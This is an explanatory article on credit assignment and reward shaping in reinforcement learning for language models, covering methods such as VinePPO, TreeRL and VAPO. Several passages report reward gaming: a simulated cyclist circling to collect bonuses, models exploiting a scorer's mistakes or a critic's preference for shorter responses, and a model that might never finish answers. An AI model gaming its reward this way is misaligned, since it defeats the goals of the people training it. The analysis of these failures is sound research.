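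The credits worked as intended in one example, where the model found the vertex of a parabola in eight steps. Deciding to complete the square earned +0.2, carrying it out earned +0.5, and the other six steps earned 0. These credits add up to 0.7 and the final answer was correct, which implies that the model started with about a 0.3 chance of success. Most steps in a sample from the MATH dataset (competition problems for high-school students) likewise had little or no advantage.

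To test the value estimates, Kazemnejad and colleagues computed reference values from 256 continuations per prefix. With DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, between 70% and 90% of VinePPO's estimates fell within 0.05 of the reference, while the share for ordinary PPO's critic slowly rose to 65%. Both methods look more accurate on this measure when a prefix is already nearly certain to lead to success or failure. VinePPO's high accuracy must come mostly from such prefixes, because each of its estimates averages nine 0-or-1 scores and is therefore a multiple of 1/9, which can never be within 0.05 of 0.5.

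A harder test sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether each method ranked the best one highest. VinePPO usually did, while the critic stayed close to chance for most of training. This test matters more for credit assignment, because training depends on telling good steps from bad ones at the same point in a solution.

In training, VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models tested, on both MATH and GSM8K. The table compares it with PPO on MATH:

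| Model | Seconds per update, PPO | Seconds per update, VinePPO | Reduction in updates to match PPO's best | Reduction in time to match PPO's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9 times | 3.0 times |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8 times | 1.51 times |

The two methods differed only in their value estimates, and the settings had been tuned for PPO, so this is strong evidence that better credit helps. Accuracy also improved as K rose from 1 to 3 to 9. But these responses had at most 1,024 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1, according to Zhang, averages about 23,000 on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. With steps of 100 tokens and nine continuations per step, estimating credit for one response of that length would require generating about 24 million tokens.

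### Trees of responses

VinePPO discards its continuations after using them to estimate values. An approach that needs less compute is to train on them too. The responses then form a tree, in which several endings share a beginning, and the fraction of correct endings among those that follow a step estimates the value after that step.

TreeRL builds such trees by branching where the model was least certain of its next token. In the main setup, it wrote six responses to a problem, chose two branching points in each, and sampled two new endings from each point. This gave 30 responses for about the same number of generated tokens as 16 independent ones. The credit for a step is

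(V(after step) − V(prompt)) + (V(after step) − V(before step))

The formula is consistent with the baseline argument, even though it seems to count the step twice. In a deterministic environment, V(after step) is the Q-value of the step. Each bracket subtracts a different baseline from it, and neither baseline depends on the step chosen. With exact values, the average update therefore has the usual direction and twice the usual size.

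TreeRL also divides the credit of a shared step by the square root of the number of responses that contain it, to prevent overfitting. Counting every response in full would give shared steps the same weight as in ordinary sampling, so the division departs from the policy gradient by giving them less.

Hou and colleagues compared TreeRL with training on independent responses. TreeRL had higher average accuracy across six mathematics and programming benchmarks: 44.5% versus 41.6% with Qwen-2.5-14B, 29.3% versus 27.2% with GLM4-9B, and 65.8% versus 64.5% with a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Sampling took about twice as long with TreeRL because the software had to generate in rounds.

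It isn't clear that better credit caused these gains. When Hou and colleagues trained the Qwen model on only 16 of its 30 responses per problem, keeping the tree-based credit, the average fell by 3.2 points to about 41.3%, no better than training on 16 independent responses. Removing the second bracket of the formula lowered the score by 1.3 points, so the credit rule seems to matter somewhat. But much of the advantage probably came from having more responses to train on.

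*OPTS-TTPO* handles the weighting problem more carefully. If three endings branch from one prefix and the trainer counts every stretch of text in the tree once, the endings together count three times as much as the prefix. Exact advantages would not fix this, because the error is in how often each prefix appears. Giving each ending a weight of one third does. In a test with Qwen3-1.7B, adding 15 endings without weights raised the relative bias of the gradient from 0.125 to 0.488. With weights, the bias stayed between 0.122 and 0.126.

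The weights remove the bias only if the trainer chooses the branching points without looking at what came after them. *OPTS-TTPO* does look, and accepts some bias in return for spending its samples where they are most useful. Its rule follows from the decomposition. Without luck terms, the advantages after a prefix add up to R − V(s), so V(s) − R is the expected gain from discarding the old ending and sampling a new one. For the response ab in the two-token example, the gain is 0.5 at the prompt and 0.8 at the prefix a. Restarting at a is better, since the mistake came afterwards. The full rule uses estimated advantages and can penalize long endings. (Restarts can also help to find rare successes, which is a separate use.)

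Determinism also permits max backup, which credits the tokens before a branch with the score of the best ending instead of the mean. If three endings from the same prefix score 0, 0 and 1, the prefix gets credit for 1 instead of 0.33. Repeating the same tokens in a deterministic environment would earn the 1 again, but in a random environment the 1 might have been luck, so *OPTS-TTPO* uses the mean for Atari games with sticky actions. Even for text, the best of three endings overstates how well the current model does from that prefix, so max backup adds its own bias.

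At 4,096 rollouts per update, OPTS-TTPO beat PPO on all four Qwen3 models tested, by 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points in average accuracy on 902 mathematics problems. DAPO, a successor to GRPO that doesn't use tree search, did just as well on the strongest model (68.9% against 68.8%). The tests that separated the effects of the components used simulated robots, where the full method improved on PPO by 18.7% on average and a version without the branch weights improved on it by 11.5%.

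### Borrowing from similar responses

Trees still need extra sampling, but values can also be estimated by reusing the ordinary group of responses to each problem. Because prefixes never merge, two responses that have reached the same point in a proof still count as different states, with one score each. This approach therefore needs a way to decide which prefixes are similar enough to pool.

*Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of doing this. Numca treats two prefixes as equivalent if they contain the same numbers, and averages the final scores of all responses that reached that set of numbers. If only one response reached it, the estimate is that response's score. Hista compares the model's hidden states, the internal activations it computes while reading the text, to find the most similar prefixes among responses to the same problem. It then averages the final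 scores of those responses, giving closer matches more weight.

The table gives the mean absolute error of several estimates for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The first four methods used 40 responses per problem. The last three rows are restarts with one, two or three continuations:

| Estimate | Problems with many numbers | Other mathematics | Science | General questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
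| Group average | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.202 | 0.157 |
| Trained critic | 0.159 | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.185 | 0.144 |
| Numca | 0.132 | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.200 | 0.154 |
| Hista | 0.142 | 0.145 | 0.173 | 0.157 | 0.119 |
| 1 continuation | 0.223 | 0.235 | 0.272 | 0.283 | 0.162 |
| 2 continuations | 0.133 | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.139 | 0.113 |
| 3 continuations | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.134 | 0.114 | 0.083 |

Hista is about as accurate as generating two fresh continuations from every prefix, but it doesn't generate any. Numca does well only where there are many numbers to match. All the errors in the table are somewhat inflated, because the reference values came from just 20 continuations. For a prefix with a true value of 0.5, even a perfect estimate would differ from such a reference by about 0.09 on average.

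Better value estimates led to only modest gains in training. Adding Hista to DAPO raised average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks from 19.6% to 21.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and from 57.2% to 58.3% for the largest, while the models in between gained 0.5 to 0.7 points. With Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy fell from 46.3% to 45.9%. Hista also did not improve GSPO, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a conflict with GSPO's treatment of the whole response as one unit. VinePPO's gains were larger, but they were over PPO and on shorter answers, so the two sets of results are hard to compare. Still, Hista uses far less compute than VinePPO and adds almost none to training, so even a half-point gain may be worthwhile.

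### Process reward models

A process reward model is a separately trained network that scores the steps of a response. Zhang argues that these models are a form of credit assignment, and the way developers label the training data supports this. Math-Shepherd, an early example, samples continuations from each step and labels the step as correct if enough of them reach the right answer. In effect, the network learns to predict the result of a restart, so the trainer doesn't have to run one.

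Scoring a step by the chance of success after it gives very different results from scoring it by the change in that chance, which is the step's advantage. In the parabola example, the chance of success was roughly 0.3 after the first step, 0.5 after the second and 1 after each of the remaining six. A model that scores each step by the chance of success would give the highest score to all six, including five routine steps after the real work was over. Scoring by the change gives 0.2 and 0.5 to the second and third steps, the two that mattered, and 0 to the rest.

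*From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) adopts the second kind of score for AI agents that work over many steps. A network predicts the probability p of eventual success, and an action's immediate credit is p after the action minus p before it. The actual outcome replaces the last prediction. The method then adds later changes in p, shrunk by powers of λ, which plays the same role as in PPO.

A trained scorer takes less compute to use than restarts, but it learned from one particular model's continuations. As training changes how the model finishes its answers, the true values change, and the scorer's predictions become less accurate unless it is retrained. Hou and colleagues cite this problem, and the risk that the model will learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes, as reasons to estimate credit from newly sampled trees.

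Even an up-to-date scorer separates credit from luck only when the environment is deterministic. If an agent runs a search and happens to get a useful page, the rise in p includes both the value of deciding to search and the luck of getting that page.

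## Deciding whether to train a critic

PPO's critic is typically about as large as the model it helps to train, so it takes a lot of memory and computing time, and GRPO became popular partly by doing without one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a critic does three jobs:

- Averaging over chance. In backgammon, a terrible roll of the dice can follow a good move. The critic's value for a position averages over all the possible rolls, so the move gets a fair assessment.
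- Joining trajectories. Suppose a robot has reached the same doorway ten times from the kitchen and ten times from the hall. A critic can estimate the doorway's value from all twenty runs and use that estimate to judge both routes.
- Reducing sampling noise. The agent chooses its actions at random, so the same choice leads to different scores on different runs. Comparing each score with the critic's prediction removes part of this noise.

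Text generation makes averaging over chance unnecessary, because only one prefix can follow each token.

Once two responses diverge, they never reach the same state again, so there are no trajectories to join. This is because the states form a tree, not because the transitions are deterministic. A critic that stored a separate value for every prefix would therefore learn nothing from bootstrapping. The average score of the responses that pass through a prefix equals the weighted average of the average scores for the prefixes one token longer, so working backwards gives the same number as averaging the final scores. If only one response passes through a prefix, the stored value is that response's own score, and subtracting it from that score leaves a weight of zero.

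In practice, a critic is a neural network, so it can still connect separate trajectories by generalising. It may learn that two differently worded proofs have reached the same point and give them similar values. How well it does this is an empirical question.

Sampling noise remains in full, because the model still picks its tokens at random.

### What a group average leaves in

In the two-token example, the average score is 0.5. The response ba scores 1, so a group average gives its opening b a weight of +0.5, although that token's advantage is −0.3. The sign is wrong because the model recovered from a bad start. The response bb is four times as common and gives the same opening b a weight of −0.5. The average over both is

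0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.3

So the group average is right about b on average, but it can be wrong in any one response.

The decomposition from the previous section shows what a critic could remove. A group average gives every token roughly the whole sum of the response's advantages. With an exact critic, PPO's estimate for token t is

A(t) + λ A(t+1) + λ² A(t+2) + …

where λ is the decay parameter introduced earlier. At λ = 1, the critic serves only as a baseline, which removes the advantages of earlier tokens and keeps those of later ones. At λ = 0, only the token's own advantage is left. In a random environment, every term would also include some luck.

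If the squared advantages are spread evenly over a response, an exact critic at λ = 1 removes about half the variance of the weights, averaged over all tokens. That is roughly as useful as doubling the number of responses. Lower values of λ could remove much more, but they depend more on the critic being accurate.

An exact critic would also remove the bias that comes from clipping token-level ratios. Han and Hu treat the policy gradient as a covariance between the reward and the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability. We can estimate a covariance by subtracting the mean from either quantity. Subtracting a group average does this for the reward, and "score centering", the correction at each prefix described earlier, does it for the score.

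At the prefix a in the two-token example, the expected reward is 0.8, which is 0.3 above the group average. This difference multiplies the clipped gradient's nonzero mean and biases the update. Subtracting each prefix's exact value instead of the group average would remove the difference, and with it this bias. Score centering also removes this bias, but doesn't need a critic.

### Discounting and the decay parameter

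In ordinary reinforcement learning, discounting keeps the total reward finite, expresses a preference for earlier rewards, and reduces noise by ignoring distant rewards that the current action hardly affects. Text generation doesn't need the first use, because a length limit already keeps the total finite. The other two don't apply to a single answer with an outcome reward, because the only reward comes at the end and ignoring distant rewards would mean ignoring the whole signal. This has little to do with determinism, since a backgammon game involves dice rolls and also ends with a single result.

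Even a mild discount changes the goal. If a correct answer scores 1 and the discount factor is 0.999, the score is worth 0.61 at the start of a 500-token answer and 0.37 at the start of a 1,000-token answer. If wrong answers score −1, discounting also makes a long wrong answer better than a short one. A trainer who wants brevity would do better to add an explicit length penalty.

The decay parameter λ doesn't change the goal, and with an exact critic any value gives the right average gradient. But at the common setting of 0.95, the final score has a weight of only 0.95^200 ≈ 0.00004 in the credit for a token 200 steps before the end. Nearly all of that credit comes from the critic's predictions over the next few dozen tokens, so the final score barely corrects any errors in them.

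*VAPO* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) identifies an inaccurate critic as a main cause of PPO's failures on long reasoning. Trainers often start the critic from a reward model, which is trained to score finished responses and gives misleading values for unfinished ones. If they also use λ = 0.95 to compute the critic's training targets, the critic learns mostly from its own mistaken predictions.

VAPO first trains the critic alone on complete responses from a fixed model. It then uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets, so that they are real final scores, and a smaller λ for the model's updates. That second λ depends on the response length l:

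λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

With α = 0.05, for example, λ is 0.95 for a 400-token response and 0.998 for a 10,000-token response. The weight of the final score then depends on a token's relative position in the response rather than on the number of tokens after it. The estimates for early tokens still depend almost entirely on the critic, so this only works if the critic is good.

### GRPO in classical control

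If determinism alone made a critic unnecessary, critic-free methods should also do well in other deterministic environments. *Learning Without Critics?* (De Oliveira, Frujeri et al., 2025) tested these methods on five standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot), driving an underpowered car up a hill (Mountain Car), and controlling a simulated running cheetah (HalfCheetah) and humanoid.

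De Oliveira and colleagues compared PPO, which trains a critic, with GRPO, with simpler baselines such as a running average, and with no baseline. Each method had a million steps of experience and ten runs per task. The critic-free methods performed about equally, and PPO clearly beat them on every task except CartPole. Even there, PPO often reached the maximum score of 500 before getting worse, which they attribute to too many updates with untuned settings.

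All five simulators appear to be deterministic after a random start:

- HalfCheetah and Humanoid run on MuJoCo, the deterministic physics engine. According to *Continuous Control With Ensemble Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients* (2021), the software around it randomises only the starting positions and velocities. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) also describes both tasks as deterministic by default, and its experiments had to add noise to make them random. *On the Geometry of Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (2023) repeated the same actions from the same states 100 times in several MuJoCo tasks and found them deterministic for practical purposes.
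- The documentation for Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous* calls the task a deterministic MDP with a random starting position.
- The overview page for Gymnasium's *Classic Control* tasks mentions only a random start for CartPole, but says that Acrobot also adds noise to the action. The page for Gymnasium's *Acrobot* describes the action as deterministic. In CARL, a library built on the same simulator, the code treats this noise as optional and sets it to zero by default, so the standard task is almost certainly deterministic.

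Determinism alone therefore can't explain why critic-free methods succeed on text. A more likely explanation is that a critic can still join trajectories in these tasks. A running cheetah passes through similar positions with every stride, so what the critic learns from one stride helps it judge the next. De Oliveira and colleagues instead emphasise that language tasks usually have a single final reward, responses that end naturally, and a model that is already competent before reinforcement learning starts.

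Some of PPO's lead in this comparison may come from updating more often. PPO updated after 128 steps from each of eight parallel simulators, while the critic-free methods waited for whole episodes. Episodes in Gymnasium's HalfCheetah always last 1,000 steps, so a million steps gave PPO about 977 rounds of updates and the others 125. However, learning before an episode ends is itself one of the benefits of a critic. In a separate test of PPO, bootstrapping was essential on HalfCheetah, helped on Acrobot and hurt on CartPole.

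Each group also mixed episodes with different starting states, whereas in language training all the responses in a group share a prompt. Groups of 8 generally did better than larger ones, and de Oliveira and colleagues suspect that the mixing is the reason. The starting states were similar, however. Acrobot's angles and angular velocities all start within 0.1 of zero. A cleaner test would start every episode in a group from the same state, which is easy to do in a simulator.

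### Explanations for critic-free success

The simplest explanation is that the gradient is correct on average and a well-pretrained model needs only moderate changes, so training on enough samples will produce them. Two papers from 2026 argue that this explanation is incomplete.

*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how every token's probability changed after a single GRPO update. Nearly half the tokens moved in the opposite direction to their weight, so many tokens in correct responses became less likely and many in incorrect responses became more likely. The paper calls this "token flipping". It largely disappeared when the model was trained only on correct responses.

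The two-token example shows the same effect. The opening b in ba has a positive weight, but a typical update makes b less likely because bb is more common. Cheng and colleagues show that tokens also affect each other across different prefixes, because they share the model's weights. To a first approximation, the change in the log-probability of token j is proportional to

w(j) |g(j)|² + ∑ w(k) g(j)·g(k)

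where w is a token's weight, g is the gradient of its log-probability, and the sum covers all the other tokens in the batch.

They looked only at the model's last layer and found that the product g(j)·g(k) is large mainly when both tokens are the same word or word piece and the model was unsure of both. For identical tokens, the product contains the factor (1 − p(j))(1 − p(k)), where p is the probability the model gave each token. This factor is 0.25 if both probabilities are 0.5, and 0.0001 if both are 0.99.

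They tested this by leaving selected tokens out of an update. If the formula is right, the identical, low-confidence tokens should usually have raised the probability of the token under study. These tokens did so in about 75% of cases, compared with about 50% for randomly chosen tokens.

The cancellation hypothesis follows from this. The weights in a group sum to zero, so for anything equally common in correct and incorrect responses, the upward and downward pushes cancel. The remaining update favors whatever is more common in the correct ones. This net effect is the covariance that Han and Hu describe, estimated from one group. The model's network thus does some of the joining that a critic would do.

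Cheng and colleagues also used restarts to estimate the value of individual tokens. In both correct and incorrect responses, tokens that became more likely had higher values than those that became less likely. The differences were small (reported in thousandths), and any policy gradient method that works should favour better tokens, so this isn't strong evidence for cancellation. Putting correct and incorrect responses in separate updates caused a large drop in performance. That fits the cancellation hypothesis better, although such lopsided updates could harm training for other reasons.

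Ordinary training software can also interfere with cancellation. Cheng and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses at a time and split them into four updates. A random split separates responses to the same prompt, so they tried keeping those responses together. They also tried waiting until each batch had enough correct and incorrect responses. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks:

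| Model | Ordinary batches | Prompts kept together | Rewards balanced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

The ordinary run collapsed on the first model, which exaggerates the gain there. Balancing the rewards also means sampling extra responses and discarding some, so those runs had more data to choose from. Keeping prompts together takes almost no extra effort, so a gain of one or two points makes it worth doing whether or not the theory is right.

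Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) propose in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that the backward pass, which computes the gradients, already contains the critic's information. They show that, in a simplified setting where actions vary smoothly, the backward pass carries an estimate of the value gradient that is correct on average. The value gradient measures how the value would change if the model's internal state changed slightly.

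Choosing a token is not smooth, so gradients can't pass through the choice itself. They can still travel back from later tokens to earlier ones through attention, the mechanism by which a language model uses earlier text. Asadulaev and colleagues bound the missing part at each step by

C √(H / log |V|)

where H is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities (a measure of its uncertainty), |V| is the size of the vocabulary and C is a constant. The missing part is therefore small when the model is nearly certain of the next token.

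The experiments used 20 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model. The task was to copy a label (A, B, C or D) from the prompt, and the reward was the probability of the right label. A score based on the theory had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the improvement from GRPO. Combining that score with the model's initial reward gave a correlation of about 0.73 with the final reward.

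This is weak evidence about credit assignment because the answer is a single token, so there are no earlier choices to credit. Asadulaev and colleagues call the setup partly "toy-like". The bound is also least helpful when several continuations are plausible, because the missing part may then be large. Credit matters most in those cases, since a model that is nearly certain has no real choice to make.

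Neither hypothesis relies on deterministic transitions. Cancellation could also occur in backgammon, and the smooth model of Asadulaev and colleagues allows random noise.

### The case for training a critic

VAPO is the best-known argument for keeping the critic. Qwen2.5-32B scored 60.4 on the AIME 2024 competition after training with VAPO, over ten points more than with DAPO, the strongest critic-free method at the time. With ordinary PPO, it scored 5. VAPO needed about 5,000 updates, and none of its runs crashed.

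Given the gap between PPO's 5 and VAPO's 60.4, a poor PPO result may be weak evidence about critics in general. But VAPO also uses several techniques from critic-free methods, including group sampling and a looser upper clipping limit, and adds training to imitate correct responses. Its ten-point lead over DAPO therefore doesn't isolate the critic's contribution.

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used a critic as the reward. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and its critic with PPO on mathematics problems. They then froze the critic and continued training the model with Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO), which replaces the answer checker with the critic's value at the end of each response, corrected for length and converted to 0 or 1. The same critic also provided the baseline.

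After 300 more updates, RFPO averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks, against 41.8% for PPO with the answer checker. The starting model scored 40.0%, so both gains were small. "Reward-free" describes only this last stage, because the critic had already learned from about 560,000 checked responses.

The measurements of the critic are more informative. They use AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct response gets a higher value than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. After only 256 tokens, the AUC across all problems was 0.958. But among attempts at the same problem, it started near 0.5 and rose to 0.60 at 1,024 tokens and 0.84 at 4,096.

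Early in a response, the critic's estimate mostly reflects how hard the problem is. The average reward of a group of responses to the same problem provides that information without a second network. The critic is more useful later in the response, once its estimates can distinguish a promising attempt from a failing one.

Li and colleagues also attribute PPO's instability on long responses to the way trainers update the model, not to the critic. In their early runs, which made 2 to 16 updates per batch, the model's entropy either collapsed or kept rising. One update per batch made training stable for hundreds of steps.

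Freezing the critic instead of training it cut each step from 582 to 421 seconds on matched batches and saved 9.4 GB of memory per GPU. If an exact critic helps about as much as doubling the number of responses, it could justify the extra time and memory, but a critic that only separates hard problems from easy ones could not.

A critic can also score unfinished responses. Li and colleagues limited training responses to 4,096 tokens, which left about half of RFPO's responses incomplete. RFPO averaged 47.6% in validation using 264 GPU-hours, while PPO with the answer checker averaged 46.6% using 327. PPO with a limit of 5,120 tokens reached 48.3% but used 388 GPU-hours. These totals exclude the GPU-hours used to train the critic beforehand.

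Using a critic as the reward is risky. When the reward was the critic's raw value, responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps, because the critic gave shorter responses higher values even among those with the same outcome. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, almost no responses finished. The model's success rate in training rose from 5.5% to 19.3%, while validation accuracy fell from 49.1% to 39.1%. All these experiments used one model on mathematics and compared RFPO with PPO, not GRPO.

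### Conditions that favour each choice

A group average works well when responses are short, there is enough compute to sample several per prompt, and the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on the same prompt. It doesn't need many responses. With RLOO's leave-one-out baseline and G responses per prompt, the variance of each response's weight is G/(G − 1) times what it would be with the prompt's exact value. That is twice as much with two responses but only 14% more with eight, at which point a better estimate of the prompt's value from a critic would help little.

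A critic is more attractive when only one response per prompt is available, as in a live conversation, when many responses reach the length limit before finishing, or when the critic can be reused in several training runs. Long responses leave more sampling noise from earlier tokens for the critic to remove, but they also require it to be accurate over thousands of tokens. On shorter reasoning tasks, restarting from partial responses, as in VinePPO, can give better value estimates than a critic. If tools or other speakers add unpredictable text, the critic again has random transitions to average over, and it may need to predict values only once per turn.

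The most useful test of an existing critic is whether it can rank attempts at the same problem. High accuracy across different problems is not enough, because a critic can achieve that from the prompt alone. If it ranks attempts no better than chance, a group average will work just as well with less compute.

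## Adding intermediate rewards without changing the goal

A trainer can estimate each token's credit from the final score, but can also add rewards along the way, such as for a correct intermediate result. The model may then learn to collect those rewards instead of answering well. In a well-known early case, a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles because it earned a bonus for moving toward its destination and lost nothing for moving away.

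Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. The trainer chooses any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and pays the change in potential at every step:

F(s, s') = Φ(s') − Φ(s)

This is called potential-based shaping. With a discount factor γ, the first term becomes γΦ(s'). They proved that the shaped problem has the same optimal policies as the original one, however badly the potential is chosen. They also proved that, apart from rescaling the rewards, any other change may lead to worse policies unless we assume more about the MDP.

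### The proof, and what a tree adds

Without a discount, the proof takes one line. Call the prompt s₀ and the prefixes after each token s₁ to s_T, where s_T is the finished response. The extra rewards add up to

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T−1)) = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If every finished response has a potential of 0, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(prompt), whatever the model wrote. The total reward of every response to the prompt shifts by the same amount, so the best response stays the best. The difference in expected reward between any two policies and the gradient of expected reward also stay the same. The intermediate potentials cancel along each path separately, so the proof also holds when transitions are random, as in a dice game.

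For text, the reverse is also true. Every scheme of extra per-token rewards that leaves the total for each finished response unchanged is potential-based. To see this, suppose the extra rewards add up to zero over every finished response, and define the potential Φ of a prefix as the extra reward collected so far. This is well defined because only one sequence of tokens leads to each prefix. Each token's extra reward is the amount collected after it minus the amount collected before it, which is Φ(s') − Φ(s). The potential is 0 at the prompt, where nothing has been collected, and 0 at the end, because the extra rewards add up to zero.

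The argument uses the zero sum only for the potential at the end. In a tree, every per-token reward is a change in some potential, including a foolish one. A bonus of 1 for each "therefore" is the change in the number of times the word has appeared. Showing that a reward has the potential-based form therefore proves nothing about text, unless the potential is also the same at the end of every response to a prompt. All the guarantee really says is "do not change the totals". (In chess, different move orders can reach the same position with different bonuses collected, so some rewards do not have the potential-based form at all.)

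Keeping the totals unchanged preserves the best behaviour, but other changes to the rewards can preserve it too. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give the exact condition for agents that use tools, which is that at every point, any action that is best for the step rewards must also be best for the final outcome. Doubling every score meets this condition, for example. However, the condition only preserves the optimum, which real training rarely reaches. Keeping the totals unchanged also preserves the average direction of every update during training.

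### What shaping does to the learner

In the two-token example, let the potentials be 0.8 for the prefix a, 0.2 for the prefix b, 0.5 for the prompt and 0 for finished responses. The rewards are then:

| Response | Score | First token's reward | Second token's reward | Shaped total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | +0.3 | +0.2 | 0.5 |
| ab | 0 | +0.3 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| ba | 1 | −0.3 | +0.8 | 0.5 |
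| bb | 0 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

Every total is 0.5 below the score. The token rewards equal the earlier advantages because these potentials happen to be the true values. How much this helps depends on the learning algorithm.

Some policy gradient methods weight each token by its reward-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that token onward. The later potentials cancel in this sum, leaving R − Φ(prefix), so the potential acts as a baseline. After the prefix a, the second token's weight is 0.2 if the response succeeds and −0.8 if it fails. Its average squared weight is 0.16, compared with 0.25 when the baseline is 0.5 everywhere. If the trainer swaps the two potentials by mistake, the average squared weight rises to 0.52. The average gradient is the same in all three cases. The first token's weight is R − 0.5 regardless of the potentials of a and b, so they don't reduce its noise.

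When each response gets one score, the total of its rewards, shaping subtracts the same 0.5 from every total. The group baselines of GRPO and RLOO remove that shift, so the update is exactly the same as without shaping. If adding up step rewards does change what GRPO learns, the step rewards must have changed the differences between totals.

**A critic with short-range advantage estimates.** If the critic starts at zero everywhere and λ = 0, each token's credit is its own reward plus the change in the critic's estimate. The first token then gets no credit until the critic has learned something, whereas with shaping it gets +0.3 or −0.3 from the first update. With the swapped potentials, choosing a as the first token initially gets −0.3, which trains the model in the wrong direction until the critic learns to offset the potentials. An exact critic for the shaped rewards predicts V − Φ, so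 the potentials cancel and the credit is V(s') − V(s), as it would be without shaping.

In this last case, shaping changes how fast the policy learns but not what it eventually learns. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), proved that for learners that store their Q-values in a table, shaping produces the same updates as starting the table at the potential. The proof doesn't cover PPO's critic, which is a neural network, but it suggests that starting the critic from a good potential could give much of the benefit of shaping.

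### Potentials that do not end at zero

In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) showed how shaping can fail at the end of an episode. In his example, one final state gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while another gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. Without a discount, reaching the first is worth 110 and reaching the second is worth 1,000, so the agent wrongly learns to prefer the second.

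Setting the potential to 0 at the end solves the problem, because the last step then subtracts the potential of the state before it. The final token of aa therefore earns only 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, even though the answer is right. Leaving out the bonus on the last step would not be enough, because the states just before the end can also have different potentials.

Subtracting the potential at the last step can discourage an agent from finishing, at least early in training. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) trained simulated robots with potentials learned from an AI model's comparisons of images. They capped the potential at 0.9 and the reward for reaching the goal was 1, so the total reward for the last step was always positive.

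A length limit also ends the episode, and Grześ points out that the potential must be 0 wherever a trajectory stops. Suppose a trainer forgets to set it to 0, and a response hits the limit at a prefix with a potential of 0.8. If the prompt's potential is 0.5, the response's total reward is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Finishing would give a total of 0.5 for a correct answer and −0.5 for an incorrect one, which averages p − 0.5 if the model's chance of being right is p. Hitting the limit therefore gives more reward than finishing whenever p is below 0.8, the potential of the prefix. The model could learn to write promising openings and never finish an answer.

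The exception is that some trainers treat a cut-off as an interruption and use the critic's estimate in place of the missing ending. A critic trained on shaped rewards estimates V − Φ, so the potential at the cut-off must be kept for the estimate and the potential to add up to V.

### Two invariance claims for language models

In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) spread a reward model's score for a finished response over the response's tokens without training anything new. A reward model computes attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the model's internal summary of the text. They averaged these weights in the last layer, rescaled them to add up to 1 over the response, and gave each token its share of the score as a reward.

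The proof uses the running total of the shares as the potential. At the end of the response, this potential equals the full score rather than 0, so the first version of the method, which adds the shares to the usual final score, doubles every response's total reward. This preserves the ranking of responses but halves the relative weight of any reference-model penalty. A second version gives a fraction β of the score as shares and the rest at the end, which leaves the totals unchanged.

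In both versions, the shares depend on the finished response, so a prefix has no single potential. Rewards for earlier tokens then depend on tokens the model has not yet written, and a reward-to-go method can't safely ignore those rewards when updating later tokens. Suppose one choice of last token leads to a score of 1 and receives half of it, while another leads to a score of 0.9 and receives nine tenths of it. With β = 1, the first earns 0.5 and the second earns 0.81, so training favours the worse ending. Chan and colleagues report faster and more stable training in three settings, and strong results even with β = 1, so the distortion may often be small.

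Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, make a stronger claim about a different bonus. They trained a "thinking reward model" on pairs of correct solutions to prefer the better-organised and more efficient one. They then used it in GRPO, where a wrong answer scores 0 and a correct one scores

1 − α + αq

Here q is the quality of the reasoning, between 0 and 1, and α is 0.2. Their theorem states that this preserves the set of optimal policies.

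The new reward does not preserve the set of optimal policies. Suppose two correct solutions have quality scores of 0.9 and 0.5. The original reward gives both 1, so a model that always writes either one is optimal. The new reward gives them 0.98 and 0.90, so only the first is optimal. In the proof, the changes in potential add up to the finished response's quality score, a term that should be zero. A later step treats the finished response as if the model still had actions to take. The potential also depends on whether the final answer is correct, which a prefix usually does not determine.

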